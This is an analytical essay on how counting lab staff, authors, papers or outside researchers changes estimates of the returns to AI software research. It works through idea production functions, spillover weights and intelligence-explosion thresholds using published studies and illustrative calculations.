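
Economists had to decide whose research to count long before the question arose for AI. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of computer chips as it did in the early 1970s. That number depends on which companies' research they counted, and the working-paper version includes several alternatives.

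The data cover research spending by 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. Bloom and colleagues divided this spending by the wage of college graduates to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. Their narrow measure multiplies each firm's research by the share of its patents that are in semiconductors, so the share acts much like a spillover weight. Their broad measure includes all research by specialist chip firms and uses patents only to pick out the semiconductor research of conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung. In the table, r is the growth rate of chip density, 0.35 a year, divided by the growth rate of research.

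| Whose research counts | Increase, 1971–2014 | Growth a year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8-fold | 0.048 | 7.3 |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 0.068 | 5.1 |
| Broad, with conglomerates at half weight | 26-fold | 0.076 | 4.6 |
| Intel only | 347-fold | 0.136 | 2.6 |

Counting only Intel's research, the closest equivalent of the labs-only rule, halves r compared with the baseline. In 1971 Intel did 0.4% of the industry's research, and a company that starts so small can grow much faster than its industry.

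Weighting by patents had the opposite effect. Semiconductors accounted for about 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8% in 2010, so the narrow measure counts a shrinking share of Intel's spending. A narrow count can therefore grow quickly if it includes only the leaders, or slowly if it includes only the relevant work.

Bloom and colleagues asked whether research productivity had fallen. The choice of research measure hardly affected their answer, because research grew at least eightfold on every measure while chip density rose at a steady rate. They also argued that they could ignore spillovers from fields such as materials science, because these would make chip research look more productive over time. But this argument addresses only the direction of the change. For AI, the exact size of r also matters, because many estimates are close to 1.

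For corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" selected research by its purpose. It measured progress by crop yields, so it counted research on breeding, bioengineering and crop protection, and left out research on farm machinery, management and what happens after the harvest.

The choice of output is also open to dispute. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, a working paper published by the US Census Bureau, uses 46 years of data on US firms' patents and reports that researchers have become more productive at patenting.

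### Counting authors

To measure research on AI software, Erdil and colleagues used OpenAlex, a database of research papers, to count the people who had published on a subject. For computer vision, they took papers labelled with both vision and deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Everyone who published such a paper counts once, so a professor with ten papers counts the same as a student with one. University and company researchers also count equally, but people who publish nothing aren't counted.

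Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed for a given performance in vision halved every nine months, so efficiency grew at a rate of 0.92 a year. Erdil and colleagues report a simple ratio of efficiency growth to author growth of 1.45, so the number of authors must have grown at about 0.64 a year. In reinforcement learning from 2015 to 2019, the ratio was 1.66 and the number of authors grew at about 0.46 a year. A Bayesian method, which starts from a wide range of possible values and narrows it with the data, gave central estimates of 1.44 for vision and 1.58 for reinforcement learning. Both estimates are very uncertain because there was only one average rate of software progress for each field.

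These are high growth rates for a count that includes universities. Deep learning was still a small speciality in 2012, so its authors started from a low base, as the labs did later. In two older fields, the number of authors grew at less than 0.1 a year. The central estimates of r in those fields were 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles called satisfiability problems and 1.1 for linear programming, a method of optimisation. Whether the number of outsiders has grown slowly therefore depends on which outsiders an analyst counts and over what period.

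Epoch AI gives more weight to an estimate for the chess program Stockfish, because the data are much better. The input is the number of tests that volunteers' computers run each day on proposed changes to the program. Tests grew at 0.23 a year and efficiency at 0.55, so the ratio of efficiency growth to test growth was 2.4. But when Erdil and colleagues fitted the idea production function to the whole path of progress, they got an r of only 0.83.

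The ratio was misleading because Stockfish had not settled into steady growth. With an r of 0.83, growth in tests of 0.23 a year can sustain progress of only about 0.19 a year, so Stockfish was improving at nearly three times the sustainable rate. Much of the gain came in a single jump in 2020, when the program adopted a small neural network for judging positions. That technique came from computer shogi (Japanese chess), so a count of Stockfish tests excludes the work of the people who invented it. If AI software is also improving faster than current growth in research could sustain, dividing growth rates will overstate r for AI too.

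### Estimates that reuse the same data

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, started from these estimates and added one for algorithms in general, which was that the typical algorithm became 28% more efficient each year. To measure research, they used the growth in US programming jobs from 1970 to 2014 (12-fold) and in computer science degrees (20- to 25-fold). These increases amount to about 7% a year and give an r of 4. This is the widest count in any of the studies, and most programmers never try to improve an algorithm. Eth and Davidson advise treating the count with great caution.

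Eth and Davidson then argued that improvements after a model's initial training could raise r by up to a factor of two, and that new capabilities could plausibly do the same. Their best guess was an r of 1 to 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 for a future where computing hardware stops growing. Their final range therefore depends as much on these adjustments as on which researchers they counted.

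Davidson and Thomas Houlden later used a central estimate of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. According to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), these figures are also based on computer vision. Several studies' estimates that r is a little above 1 are therefore partly based on the same field. Tadepalli also describes a 2025 forecast by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, as using the same kind of idea production function. That forecast gives a prominent role to research taste, the skill of choosing which directions to pursue, which no count of people can measure.

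### Language models by two methods

Ho and Whitfill made an estimate for language models in two ways. The first was to count papers that OpenAlex labels with both natural language processing and deep learning. They counted papers rather than people because some researchers are more productive and publish more.

This gave Ho and Whitfill a central estimate of 1.89 for r, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. At the central estimate, if software efficiency improved at about 1.1 a year, the number of papers would have grown at a little under 0.6 a year. For computer vision, they got 1.26, somewhat below the 1.44 that Erdil and colleagues had got by counting authors. Ho and Whitfill also estimated λ separately and got a value above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. They consider that unrealistic but hope that their estimate of r is still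 about right.

A count of papers largely misses the people who train models at frontier labs and don't publish. The second method therefore uses OpenAI's own staff and computing from 2022 to 2025:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

The 1.1 is the growth of training efficiency in language models, the 1.3 is the growth of OpenAI's spending on compute, and the 0.85 is the growth of its staff. Ho and Whitfill inferred the weights, two-thirds for compute and one-third for labour, from OpenAI's budget. A company that spends efficiently will buy chips and hire staff until the last dollar spent on each is equally useful, and each weight then equals that input's share of spending.

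In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, so compute made up 59% of the total. Counting only research staff and including their equity raised compute's share to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill averaged the two shares. The choice of share hardly changes r, which is 0.99 with the lower share and 0.93 with the higher one.

Other choices matter more. If staff were the only input, r would be 1.1/0.85, or 1.29, so including compute is enough to move the estimate below 1. Ho and Whitfill also mention that AI companies are almost doubling their staff each year, a growth rate of just under 0.7. With compute included, using that rate instead of 0.85 gives an r of about 1.0.

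The compute figure is the growth rate of spending, but a dollar buys more computing each year. If computing per dollar rises 1.3-fold a year, as Barnett estimates, the amount of compute grew at a rate of about 1.56, and r falls to 0.83. OpenAI's compute for experiments may also have grown at a different rate from its total compute.

### What both methods leave out

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that both methods omit spillovers, since the paper count leaves out other fields of AI and the OpenAI figures leave out everyone who works elsewhere. They don't know how best to correct this. It is hard to tell relevant vision papers from irrelevant ones, and adding academic research would also require a history of academic compute, which nobody has.

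They think academia has grown more slowly than the labs, so including it would raise r. As evidence, they point out that OpenAI more than doubled its stock of compute in a year. Companies also own a growing share of the world's AI chip clusters, and universities produce a shrinking share of notable models. This is good evidence that academic compute has grown more slowly, but only indirect evidence about the number of academic researchers. A university group that can't afford to train a notable model may still have hired more people and published more ideas.

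Adding outsiders to the paper count might not raise r. The number of researchers publishing deep-learning papers on vision grew at 0.64 a year between 2012 and 2022, slightly faster than the rate Ho and Whitfill's estimate implies for language papers. If that growth continued, including vision would leave r about the same or lower it a little.

With OpenAI's figures, the choice of which researchers to count affects r less when compute is included as an input. Suppose that adding academics to the count lowers the growth of labour from 0.85 to 0.4 but leaves the growth of compute at 1.3, since companies own most of the chips. Then r rises from 0.96 to 1.10. If labour were the only input, the same change would raise r from 1.29 to 2.75.

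Ho and Whitfill think experiments would be more informative than further work with the existing data. One experiment could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and record how much each discovers, which would measure the weight on compute directly. Another could test whether methods that work in small models still work in large ones. This would show how seriously to take their counterargument to including academia, that outside methods may be of little use at frontier scale. But few organisations have enough compute to run this test.

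### How compute and researchers combine

Whitfill and Wu used their panel of four labs to estimate how easily labs can replace compute with staff, rather than to estimate r. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is the percentage by which a lab raises its compute per employee when staff become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If it is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a lab short of chips can make up for this with more thinking. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one holds back progress.

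Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity at 2.58 when they measured compute by the amount of calculation. When they measured it by the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero. The results differ because calculation has become much cheaper relative to staff, while an experiment on the scale of the latest models has become more expensive.

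Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute. The number of frontier-sized experiments per lab therefore never changes in their data. If we replace the 1.3 in Ho and Whitfill's formula with zero growth in experiments, research input grows at only 0.28 a year and r rises to 3.9. The real number of experiments has probably changed, so this isn't a serious estimate, but it shows that how an analyst measures compute can matter more than which researchers the analyst counts.

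*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post by Tom Davidson, considers a case in which compute and labour are only weakly complementary. In that case, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster, but no more than that. (With an elasticity of 0.83 and equal weights on the two inputs, the limit is 2^5, or 32.)

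The elasticity matters less for measuring r from past growth. If the lab spends efficiently and neither input has changed too much, a 1% rise in either input raises research input by roughly 1% times that input's share of spending, whatever the elasticity. Ho and Whitfill's weights can therefore be about right for 2022 to 2025, even if they would be badly wrong after AI labour had grown a thousandfold on the same chips.

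### Lab staff as the only input

Tadepalli's main estimate uses staff alone. It puts the growth of research at 0.86 a year since late 2022, based on Ho and Whitfill's 0.85 for OpenAI and 0.88 for AI labs generally.

For software efficiency, Tadepalli mainly wants to know how quickly the computing needed to run a model of given ability falls. Tadepalli gives half the weight to an estimate of 1.17 a year, based on the prices of open-weight models, and splits the other half among three estimates of training efficiency (0.99, 0.92 and 0.09). The weighted average is 0.92, so the efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

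In this model, progress accelerates only if AI also takes over new research tasks quickly enough. The estimated return for this second condition is 3.45, well above 1. Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. In the rest, the efficiency condition is usually the one that fails.

Tadepalli calculates that learning the true growth of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, while learning the true growth of research input would remove only 11%. The second figure may understate how much it matters which researchers are counted. The simulations use growth in research input of between 0.64 and 1.15 a year, a range based on the labs' own staff and compute, and don't allow for the possibility that the relevant researchers include slower-growing groups outside the labs.

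In an appendix to the same paper, Tadepalli estimates that research and engineering staff across the sector grow by about 23% a year, or 0.21 in log points. That is far below the range in the simulations, and using it would raise the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 4.4. The figure is recent and covers the wider workforce, but it is weak evidence because Tadepalli gives no source and doesn't explain which companies the sector includes.

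### The estimates compared

The table lists the AI studies' input series and estimates of r. The growth rates for authors and language papers are implied by the studies' ratios or estimates. The ranges are defined differently, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Study | What it counts | Years | Growth of input | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, vision | Authors of papers | 2012–22 | 0.64 | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) |
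| Erdil and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 2015–19 | 0.46 | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) |
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | Tests of program changes | 2013–24 | 0.23 | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) |
| Forethought, algorithms in general | US programmers and computer science graduates | 1970–2014 | 0.07 | 4 |
| Forethought, best guess | Several of the above, with adjustments | – | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Based on vision | – | – | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) |
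| Ho and Whitfill, papers | Papers on language | – | just under 0.6 | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) |
| Ho and Whitfill, lab | OpenAI's staff and compute | 2022–25 | 1.15 | 0.96 |
| Whitfill and Wu | All staff at four labs, and compute | 2014–24 | – | No estimate |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Frontier-lab staff, and compute | Recent | 1.1 | About 1 |
| Tadepalli | Frontier-lab staff | Since late 2022 | 0.86 | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) |

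The estimates that use lab data are all close to 1, and most of those that count authors or papers are between 1.2 and 1.9. The studies also measure different kinds of software progress over different periods, so the difference can't all be attributed to who counts as a researcher. Ho and Whitfill's two estimates for language models are more comparable. Without compute, r is 1.29 using the OpenAI figures and 1.89 using the paper count. The paper count probably overestimates r because it misses fast-growing groups that don't publish, while the OpenAI figures probably underestimate r if outsiders matter and have grown more slowly.

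None of these studies gives outsiders a weight between 0 and 1. An author in OpenAlex counts fully if the database puts one of their papers in the right category and not at all otherwise. The studies have no equivalent of Bloom and colleagues' narrow measure of chip research, which counts part of a firm's work.

### What headcounts conceal

Whitfill and Wu took total company headcounts from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers and engineers from operations and product staff. They note that this doesn't matter if the proportions stay the same. But OpenAI became a large consumer business after releasing ChatGPT in late 2022, so the share of its staff who do research has probably fallen. If that share fell from 60% to 40% over three years, research staff would have grown at about 0.71 a year instead of 0.85. With labour as the only input, r would then be 1.54 instead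 of 1.29.

Labs could settle this by publishing data on how their staff spend their time, which agricultural statistics already include for crop research. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and weighted them by staff time, but has published only the overall results.

Headcounts also treat every researcher as equally good. Tadepalli objects that in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If labs hire the best people first, the hundredth researcher adds less than the tenth, so a headcount overstates the growth of research.

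Bloom and colleagues accounted for differences in skill by using spending instead of headcounts, since less talented researchers presumably earn less. This would be risky for AI, where competition for a few well-known people can raise their pay without producing more research. Dividing spending by the average graduate's wage would then count the higher pay as extra researchers. Erdil and colleagues raise the same general problem, that doubling research spending may not double the research.

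Counting papers avoids some of these problems but adds others. A paper on a minor variation of an existing method counts as much as the paper that introduced the Transformer. If AI tools make papers quicker to write, the number of papers can rise without any increase in research.

AI systems now do some of the research, and none of the headcounts include them. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed nothing before 2025, although they call 2024 borderline and check their results without that year. Tadepalli assumes that AI's share has been small enough to ignore, while noting that AI companies report that AI has sped up their research. These assumptions become harder to defend with every year added to the data. If AI tools made each researcher 50% more productive over two years, research input would grow by an extra 0.20 a year, and Tadepalli's 1.07 would fall to 0.87.

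Researchers outside the labs can use many of the same tools. If the tools help everyone equally, research inside and outside the labs grows faster than headcount by the same amount. If lab staff get better models, or get them earlier, lab research grows faster relative to outside research than a comparison of headcounts would show. Counting only people would then give outsiders too large a share of total research and overstate how much they raise r.

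## Counting outside researchers by weight: a worked calculation

The calculation below uses figures from the AI studies to estimate how much r would change if we gave outside researchers a fractional weight. It is an original illustration, not a published estimate. Because it leaves out compute, its results are useful for comparing ways of counting people, but not for judging how close AI is to accelerating by itself.

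The calculation starts from the labs-only r of 1.29, which is Ho and Whitfill's growth rate for software efficiency (1.1 a year) divided by their growth rate for OpenAI's staff (0.85 a year).

### How fast outside research has grown

The missing number is g_X, the growth rate of outside researchers. Ho and Whitfill thought it was lower than the labs' but had no direct figure. Two newer studies provide one, using arXiv, a website where computer scientists post papers, often before formal publication.

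In *Behind the Paper Explosion*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) matched names across papers to identify the people who posted computer science papers there. Their figures add up to 155,620 authors in 2021 and 308,583 in 2025, a growth rate of 0.17 a year. Between 2010–12 and 2023–25, the number of authors in eight AI-related categories grew 0.09 a year faster than the number in computer science as a whole. If that gap has persisted, the number of AI authors has recently grown at about 0.26 a year.

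This may overstate the growth in researchers. About three-quarters of the people who first posted a computer science paper on arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere, so some of the growth comes from existing researchers starting to use the site. Many authors also contribute little. Those who had joined since 2021 made up two-thirds of the authors in 2025 but averaged only a third of a paper each when credit for each paper is split among its coauthors. But counting authors in proportion to their output leaves the growth rate for computer science at 0.17.

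Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, counted papers in arXiv's AI category. The number of papers whose authors all worked at universities rose from 5,241 in 2021 to 18,335 in 2025, a log growth rate of 0.31 a year. Maganur and Kejriwal couldn't classify over a third of the 2025 papers, but the growth rate hardly changed when they checked samples of the unclassified papers and divided up the rest in the same proportions.

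Papers written entirely by company researchers grew at about the same rate, 0.32 a year. If universities and publishing companies have grown at the same pace, an analyst can change their relative weights without affecting r, and the only weight that matters is that of outsiders as a whole relative to lab staff.

The rest of the calculation uses 0.26 for g_X, which is between the other two figures and comes closest to counting AI researchers.

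### From headcounts to a series

Suppose that in the middle year of a five-year period, a lab has 1,000 researchers and 200,000 work outside it. These numbers are invented. Let each outsider count for 0.005 of an insider, so that together they contribute as much as the lab's own staff.

| Year | Lab staff (L) | Outsiders (X) | Weighted outsiders (wX) | Research input (E) | Growth of E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
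| 1 | 183 | 119,000 | 595 | 777 | – |
| 2 | 427 | 154,000 | 771 | 1,198 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 200,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 2,340 | 259,000 | 1,297 | 3,637 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 5,474 | 336,000 | 1,682 | 7,156 | 0.68 |

Research input grows at an average of 0.555 a year, halfway between 0.85 and 0.26, so r is 1.1/0.555, or 1.98. Including outside researchers raises r by about half.

The outsiders' share of research input falls from 77% in year 1 to 24% in year 5 because the lab is growing faster. An analyst would get an r of 2.5 using only the first two years, but 1.6 using only the last two. An analyst using a fixed weight would therefore do best to choose the outsiders' share for the middle of the period over which they measured software progress.

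The result is sensitive to small weights because there are so many outsiders. If each outsider counts as 0.001 of an insider, r is 1.46. It rises to 2.91 at a weight of 0.02 and to 4.18 if everyone counts equally, so most of the increase occurs at weights below 0.02.

The outsiders' total share is easier to judge than the value of one outsider. In Griliches's equation, that share is one half if a 1% increase in the outside pool helps as much as a 1% increase in the stock of own research. The patent studies' lowest ratio of the outside effect to the own effect is 1.7, which implies a share of 63% and an r of 2.3. But those studies covered ordinary companies and left out universities.

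The lists of methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 suggest a smaller share. Most of the methods came from outside the developer, but largely from other AI companies. If those companies have grown as fast as the lab, their researchers have the same effect on r as the lab's own researchers. Universities supplied about a fifth of the methods. If a fifth of research input came from groups growing at 0.26 and the rest from groups growing at 0.85, r would be 1.5. This estimate is rough because the lists give every method equal weight.

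### When the weight changes

A fixed weight assumes that a lab gets the same benefit from each outsider every year. The next table keeps the outsiders' contribution at half the total in the middle year but lets it grow at different rates. The second and third rows use the formulas for usable outside research, U, from the discussion of absorptive capacity.

| Assumption | Growth of outside contribution | Growth of E | r |
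|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 0.26 | 0.56 | 1.98 |
| Kamien and Zang's form, d = 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 1.57 |
| Cohen and Levinthal's form, ε = 1 | 1.11 | 0.98 | 1.12 |
| Weight falls by 0.3 a year | −0.04 | 0.41 | 2.72 |

In Cohen and Levinthal's form with ε at 1, a lab that doubles its staff can use twice the share of outside research. As in the earlier example, this puts r below the labs-only figure. Leahy and Neary point out that U scales differently in the two forms. If insiders and outsiders both double, U doubles in Kamien and Zang's form but more than doubles in Cohen and Levinthal's, quadrupling when ε is 1.

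This can't continue for long, because if the share of outside research the lab can use, γ, starts at 10% and grows with the lab's staff at 0.85 a year, it reaches 100% in 2.7 years. For the low r to be right for a whole decade, the lab would have had to start by using about 0.02% of outside research. Grünfeld's more realistic curve flattens as γ approaches 1. On that curve, if outsiders still contribute half, r is 1.17 when the lab can use 10% of outside research and 1.84 when it can use 90%.

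The last row could describe a period when rival labs stop publishing, or when labs' methods drift away from what universities can study. A fall of 0.3 a year means each outsider loses about a quarter of their value every year. The outside contribution then shrinks slightly even though the number of outsiders is growing, and r rises to 2.72.

The labs-only growth rate would be correct only if the weight on each outsider grew at a rate of 0.59 a year, the difference between the two growth rates. The weight would then rise more than tenfold in four years. Better AI tools for finding and testing papers might raise the weight, but such a large and steady increase seems unlikely.

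### The return to a lab's own research

r describes what happens when all of the research that contributes to a lab's progress grows. If AI takes over only the lab's own part, the relevant number is the own-research return, and including outsiders lowers it. In that case, an r of 1.98 may not make self-sustaining acceleration much more likely than an r of 1.29.

To see this, suppose that insiders and outsiders combine as in Griliches's equation:

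E = L^a · X^(1−a)

The exponent a is the percentage by which research input rises when lab staff rises by 1%. If a is 0.5, research input has grown at 0.555 a year and r is 1.98, as before.

Now let AI do the lab's research while outside research stays the same. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets the amount of AI labour equal to compute multiplied by efficiency, so L = kA if compute is fixed. Putting this into the idea production function gives:

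g_A = c · k^(aλ) · X^((1−a)λ) · A^(aλ−β)

Progress accelerates only if aλ is larger than β, that is, if a · r is above 1. In the example, a · r is 0.99, just below the threshold.

Counting outside researchers by weight raises r from 1.29 to 1.98 but lowers the own-research return from 1.29 to 0.99. The labs-only calculation attributes to lab staff some progress that came from the growth of outside research, which a lab can't reproduce by automating its own staff.

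This doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. Since r is g_A divided by a · g_L + (1 − a) · g_X, the own-research return is:

a · r = g_A / (g_L + ((1 − a)/a) · g_X)

The labs-only estimate is g_A / g_L. The denominator above is larger than g_L whenever outsiders matter at all (a < 1) and their number has grown (g_X > 0), so the labs-only estimate is then too high for a lab that automates alone. If the number of outsiders has also grown more slowly than lab staff, as it seems to have done, the estimate is too low for r.

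| Lab's share of research input (a) | Growth of E | r | Own-research return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.85 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 80% | 0.73 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 1.98 | 0.99 |
| 37% | 0.48 | 2.30 | 0.85 |
| 20% | 0.38 | 2.91 | 0.58 |

With these growth rates, the own-research return exceeds 1 only if the lab supplies more than 51% of its research input. The lists of methods suggest a share of 80%, which is above this threshold, and the patent studies suggest 37%, which is below it. The 80% includes rival labs, so the 80% row describes all the leading labs automating together. A single lab would have a smaller share and a lower return.

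The own-research return also depends on g_X, which is uncertain. With a = 0.5, the return is 1.08 if the number of outsiders has grown at 0.17 a year, the rate for all computer science authors, and 0.95 if it has grown at 0.31 a year, the rate for academic AI papers.

Tadepalli's labs-only return of 1.07 changes in the same way. If outsiders supply half of research input, r rises to 1.64 and the own-research return falls to 0.82. The return for Tadepalli's second condition, that AI takes over new research tasks quickly enough, is also divided by the growth of research input, so it changes in proportion. It rises from 3.45 to 5.3 if all research grows but falls to 2.6 if only the lab's does. The second condition would still hold comfortably in both cases, but whether the first holds would depend on whether outside research grows too.

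An own-research return below 1 doesn't mean that automation fails to speed up progress. The switch to AI researchers could itself cause a large jump, and outsiders would presumably keep growing in number. For example, suppose the lab supplies a quarter of research input, so that r is 2.70 and the own-research return is 0.67. If outsiders keep growing at 0.26 a year, efficiency growth eventually settles at:

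g_A = (1 − a) · r · g_X / (1 − a · r) ≈ 1.6 a year

That is about half as fast again as the 1.1 assumed for recent years, but it is a steady rate, not an accelerating one.

### Can a lab replace the outsiders?

In the equation above, a lab can never fully make up for a lack of outside research. If the number of outsiders stays fixed and a is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in lab research raises E only tenfold, however large the lab already is.

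With the simple sum E = L + wX, by contrast, the own-research return rises as the lab grows. If the lab and the outsiders contribute equally at first, a 1% increase in lab research raises the total by 0.5%, and the return is again 0.99. The outsiders' share of the sum then shrinks, so the return reaches 1.80 when the lab contributes ten times as much as they do, and it keeps rising towards the full r of 1.98. Progress therefore accelerates even if outside research stops growing.

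Progress may slow down at first. If the lab contributes a quarter of the total, so that r is 2.70, the own-research return starts at 0.67. Each gain in efficiency then slows progress a little until lab research has grown about 1.8-fold, after which progress accelerates.

Adding absorptive capacity in Kamien and Zang's form doesn't change this pattern. With d at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in lab research lets the lab use ten times as much outside research, but the lab's own discoveries still come to dominate the sum. The return to the lab's own research rises from 1.17 to 1.57.

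Which of the two cases applies depends on the elasticity of substitution between insiders and outsiders, the concept Whitfill and Wu applied to staff and compute. If it is above 1, a large enough lab can do without outsiders and eventually gets the full r. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of outside research sets a ceiling on E, and the own-research return falls towards zero. Griliches's equation assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, so we can't use estimates based on it to determine which case applies.

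AI researchers may be able to do much of what outsiders do. Barnett found that a group with eight chips could have developed about half of the listed methods, so a lab could have enough compute to let many AI researchers try ideas of that kind. In principle, enough of them could rediscover whatever outsiders would have published.

But outsiders may also be valuable because they differ from insiders. Thousands of university groups choose their own problems, and some pursue ideas that a lab would consider a waste of time. A million copies of one model might all overlook the same things. If so, more copies would be a poor substitute for outsiders, at least until the lab found a way to make the copies more varied.

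The full r also applies if the outsiders automate their own work. They can buy access to many of the labs' models or run open-weight models only a few months behind the best. Let q be the percentage by which outside research rises when AI efficiency rises by 1%. With the multiplied form, the return is then:

r · (a + (1 − a) · q)

This equals the own-research return when q is 0 and the full r when q is 1. In the example with a at 0.5, even a q of 0.1 raises the return from 0.99 to 1.09. A lab close to the threshold may therefore need only a little outside help to cross it.

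### When sectors feed each other

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of interaction across a whole economy. The model has two feedback loops. Research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research, which raises output again. Growth in the model becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

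A simplified example with two sectors, and without the second loop, shows why it matters to include spillovers:

Growth of sector 1 = c₁ · A₁^(−0.2) · A₂^0.3

Growth of sector 2 = c₂ · A₂^(−0.2) · A₁^0.3

A₁ and A₂ are the two sectors' levels of technology, and the exponents are invented. AI does the research in both sectors, and the −0.2 is the net effect of research getting harder and extra AI labour partly offsetting this. If only sector 1 improves, each doubling of its technology reduces its growth rate by 13%. An analyst who studied only sector 1, with λ = 1, would report an r of 0.83 and conclude that progress would slow down.

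However, each doubling of sector 2's technology raises sector 1's growth rate by 23%, and vice versa. If both sectors double together, each grows 7% faster than before, although neither could accelerate by itself.

Two such sectors accelerate if the product of their spillover exponents is larger than the product of their slowdown exponents. Here 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.09, which is more than 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. If spillovers ran only from sector 2 to sector 1, the first product would be zero. Sector 2 would slow down, and eventually so would sector 1, however large the spillovers it received.

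A labs-only estimate ignores spillovers, so it can be too optimistic about a lab that automates alone, as in the earlier result, and too pessimistic about a sector when outside research is automated as well, as it is here. These results are consistent because the own-research return describes a lab that speeds up while everyone it learns from stays the same, whereas in the network model the others speed up too.

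Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation, based on recent trends in AI, in which AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. This small amount of outside automation was enough to produce a singularity, the point at which the equations reach infinity, within six years. They found that bottlenecks did not prevent the singularity if AI took over further tasks quickly enough.

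The simulation isn't direct evidence about university researchers, because its other sectors are other parts of the economy and some of the feedback comes from money, not ideas. For example, if higher revenue lets a lab buy more chips, the gain belongs under compute, not in wX.

The timing also calls for caution. Ord notes that researchers who use models with a singularity generally expect reality to depart from the model before it happens. He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. For example, if the rate of progress were proportional to A · log A, efficiency would rise extremely quickly but remain finite at every date.

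Ord emphasises the generation time, which is how long one round of improvement takes to lead to the next. A singularity is impossible unless this time shrinks towards zero, no matter how large each improvement is. This is especially relevant to outsiders, because a loop that passes through them has extra steps. A lab has to release a model, outsiders have to use it and publish their results, and the lab has to find and test those results. Most of the methods traced earlier took seven months to two years to go from first description to use in a large model.

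In the basic equation, if λ is 1 and full automation starts at the recent rate of progress, the time to a singularity is 1/(g_A · (1 − β)), which is 1.8 years with an r of 1.98. Most of the acceleration would therefore be over before a lab had completed more than a few rounds of exchange with outsiders. At first the lab would work largely with ideas published before the acceleration began, so the own-research return would be a better guide to the early months than the full r. AI could shorten the delay by testing papers as soon as they appear, but some methods would still need large, slow training runs.

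### Stocks and flows

The calculations above use the number of people at work in each year, not a stock of past research, because A in the idea production function already contains the results of past research. Tadepalli shows this by adding up progress over time:

A^β = A₀^β + β · c · ∫E^λ dt

A₀ is efficiency at the start, and the integral is all the research done since then, adjusted for duplication. If λ is 1, each researcher-year adds the same amount to A^β, no matter when it happened. So A^β is a kind of research stock that doesn't depreciate.

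If an analyst replaces E in the idea production function with a stock, past research enters twice, once through the stock and once through A. The mistake is obvious if we imagine that everyone stops work. The stock is still positive, so the equation implies that software keeps improving with nobody working on it. (Some improvement might continue for a while as labs adopted ideas they already had, but the equation doesn't represent that delay.)

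A research stock is appropriate when the left-hand side of the equation is the level of technology or output, as in Griliches's equation. The idea production function has the rate of improvement on the left, so the current flow of research belongs on the right.

The choice doesn't affect r when research grows steadily, but research at frontier labs hasn't. Suppose a lab's staff grew at 0.2 a year for a long time and then at 0.85 for three years. With the usual 15% depreciation, its research stock would grow at an average of only 0.62 a year over those three years. Using the stock would give an r of 1.77 instead of 1.29. This increase comes entirely from counting old research twice, and it is larger than the increase from assuming that a fifth of research input comes from slower-growing outsiders.

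An outside paper that no lab has used yet isn't part of A, so counting it when a lab adopts it isn't double counting. But a stock of all outside papers would also include those the lab adopted years ago, which are already in A. A better measure is the flow of outside research from an earlier year, lagged by the time labs take to adopt new methods.

The delay before outsiders' ideas reach a lab can affect r. In Maganur and Kejriwal's figures, academic AI papers grew at 0.31 a year between 2023 and 2025 but at 0.43 a year between 2022 and 2024. With outsiders supplying half of a lab's research input, r for 2023–25 is 1.90 if their ideas arrive at once and 1.72 if they take a year to arrive.
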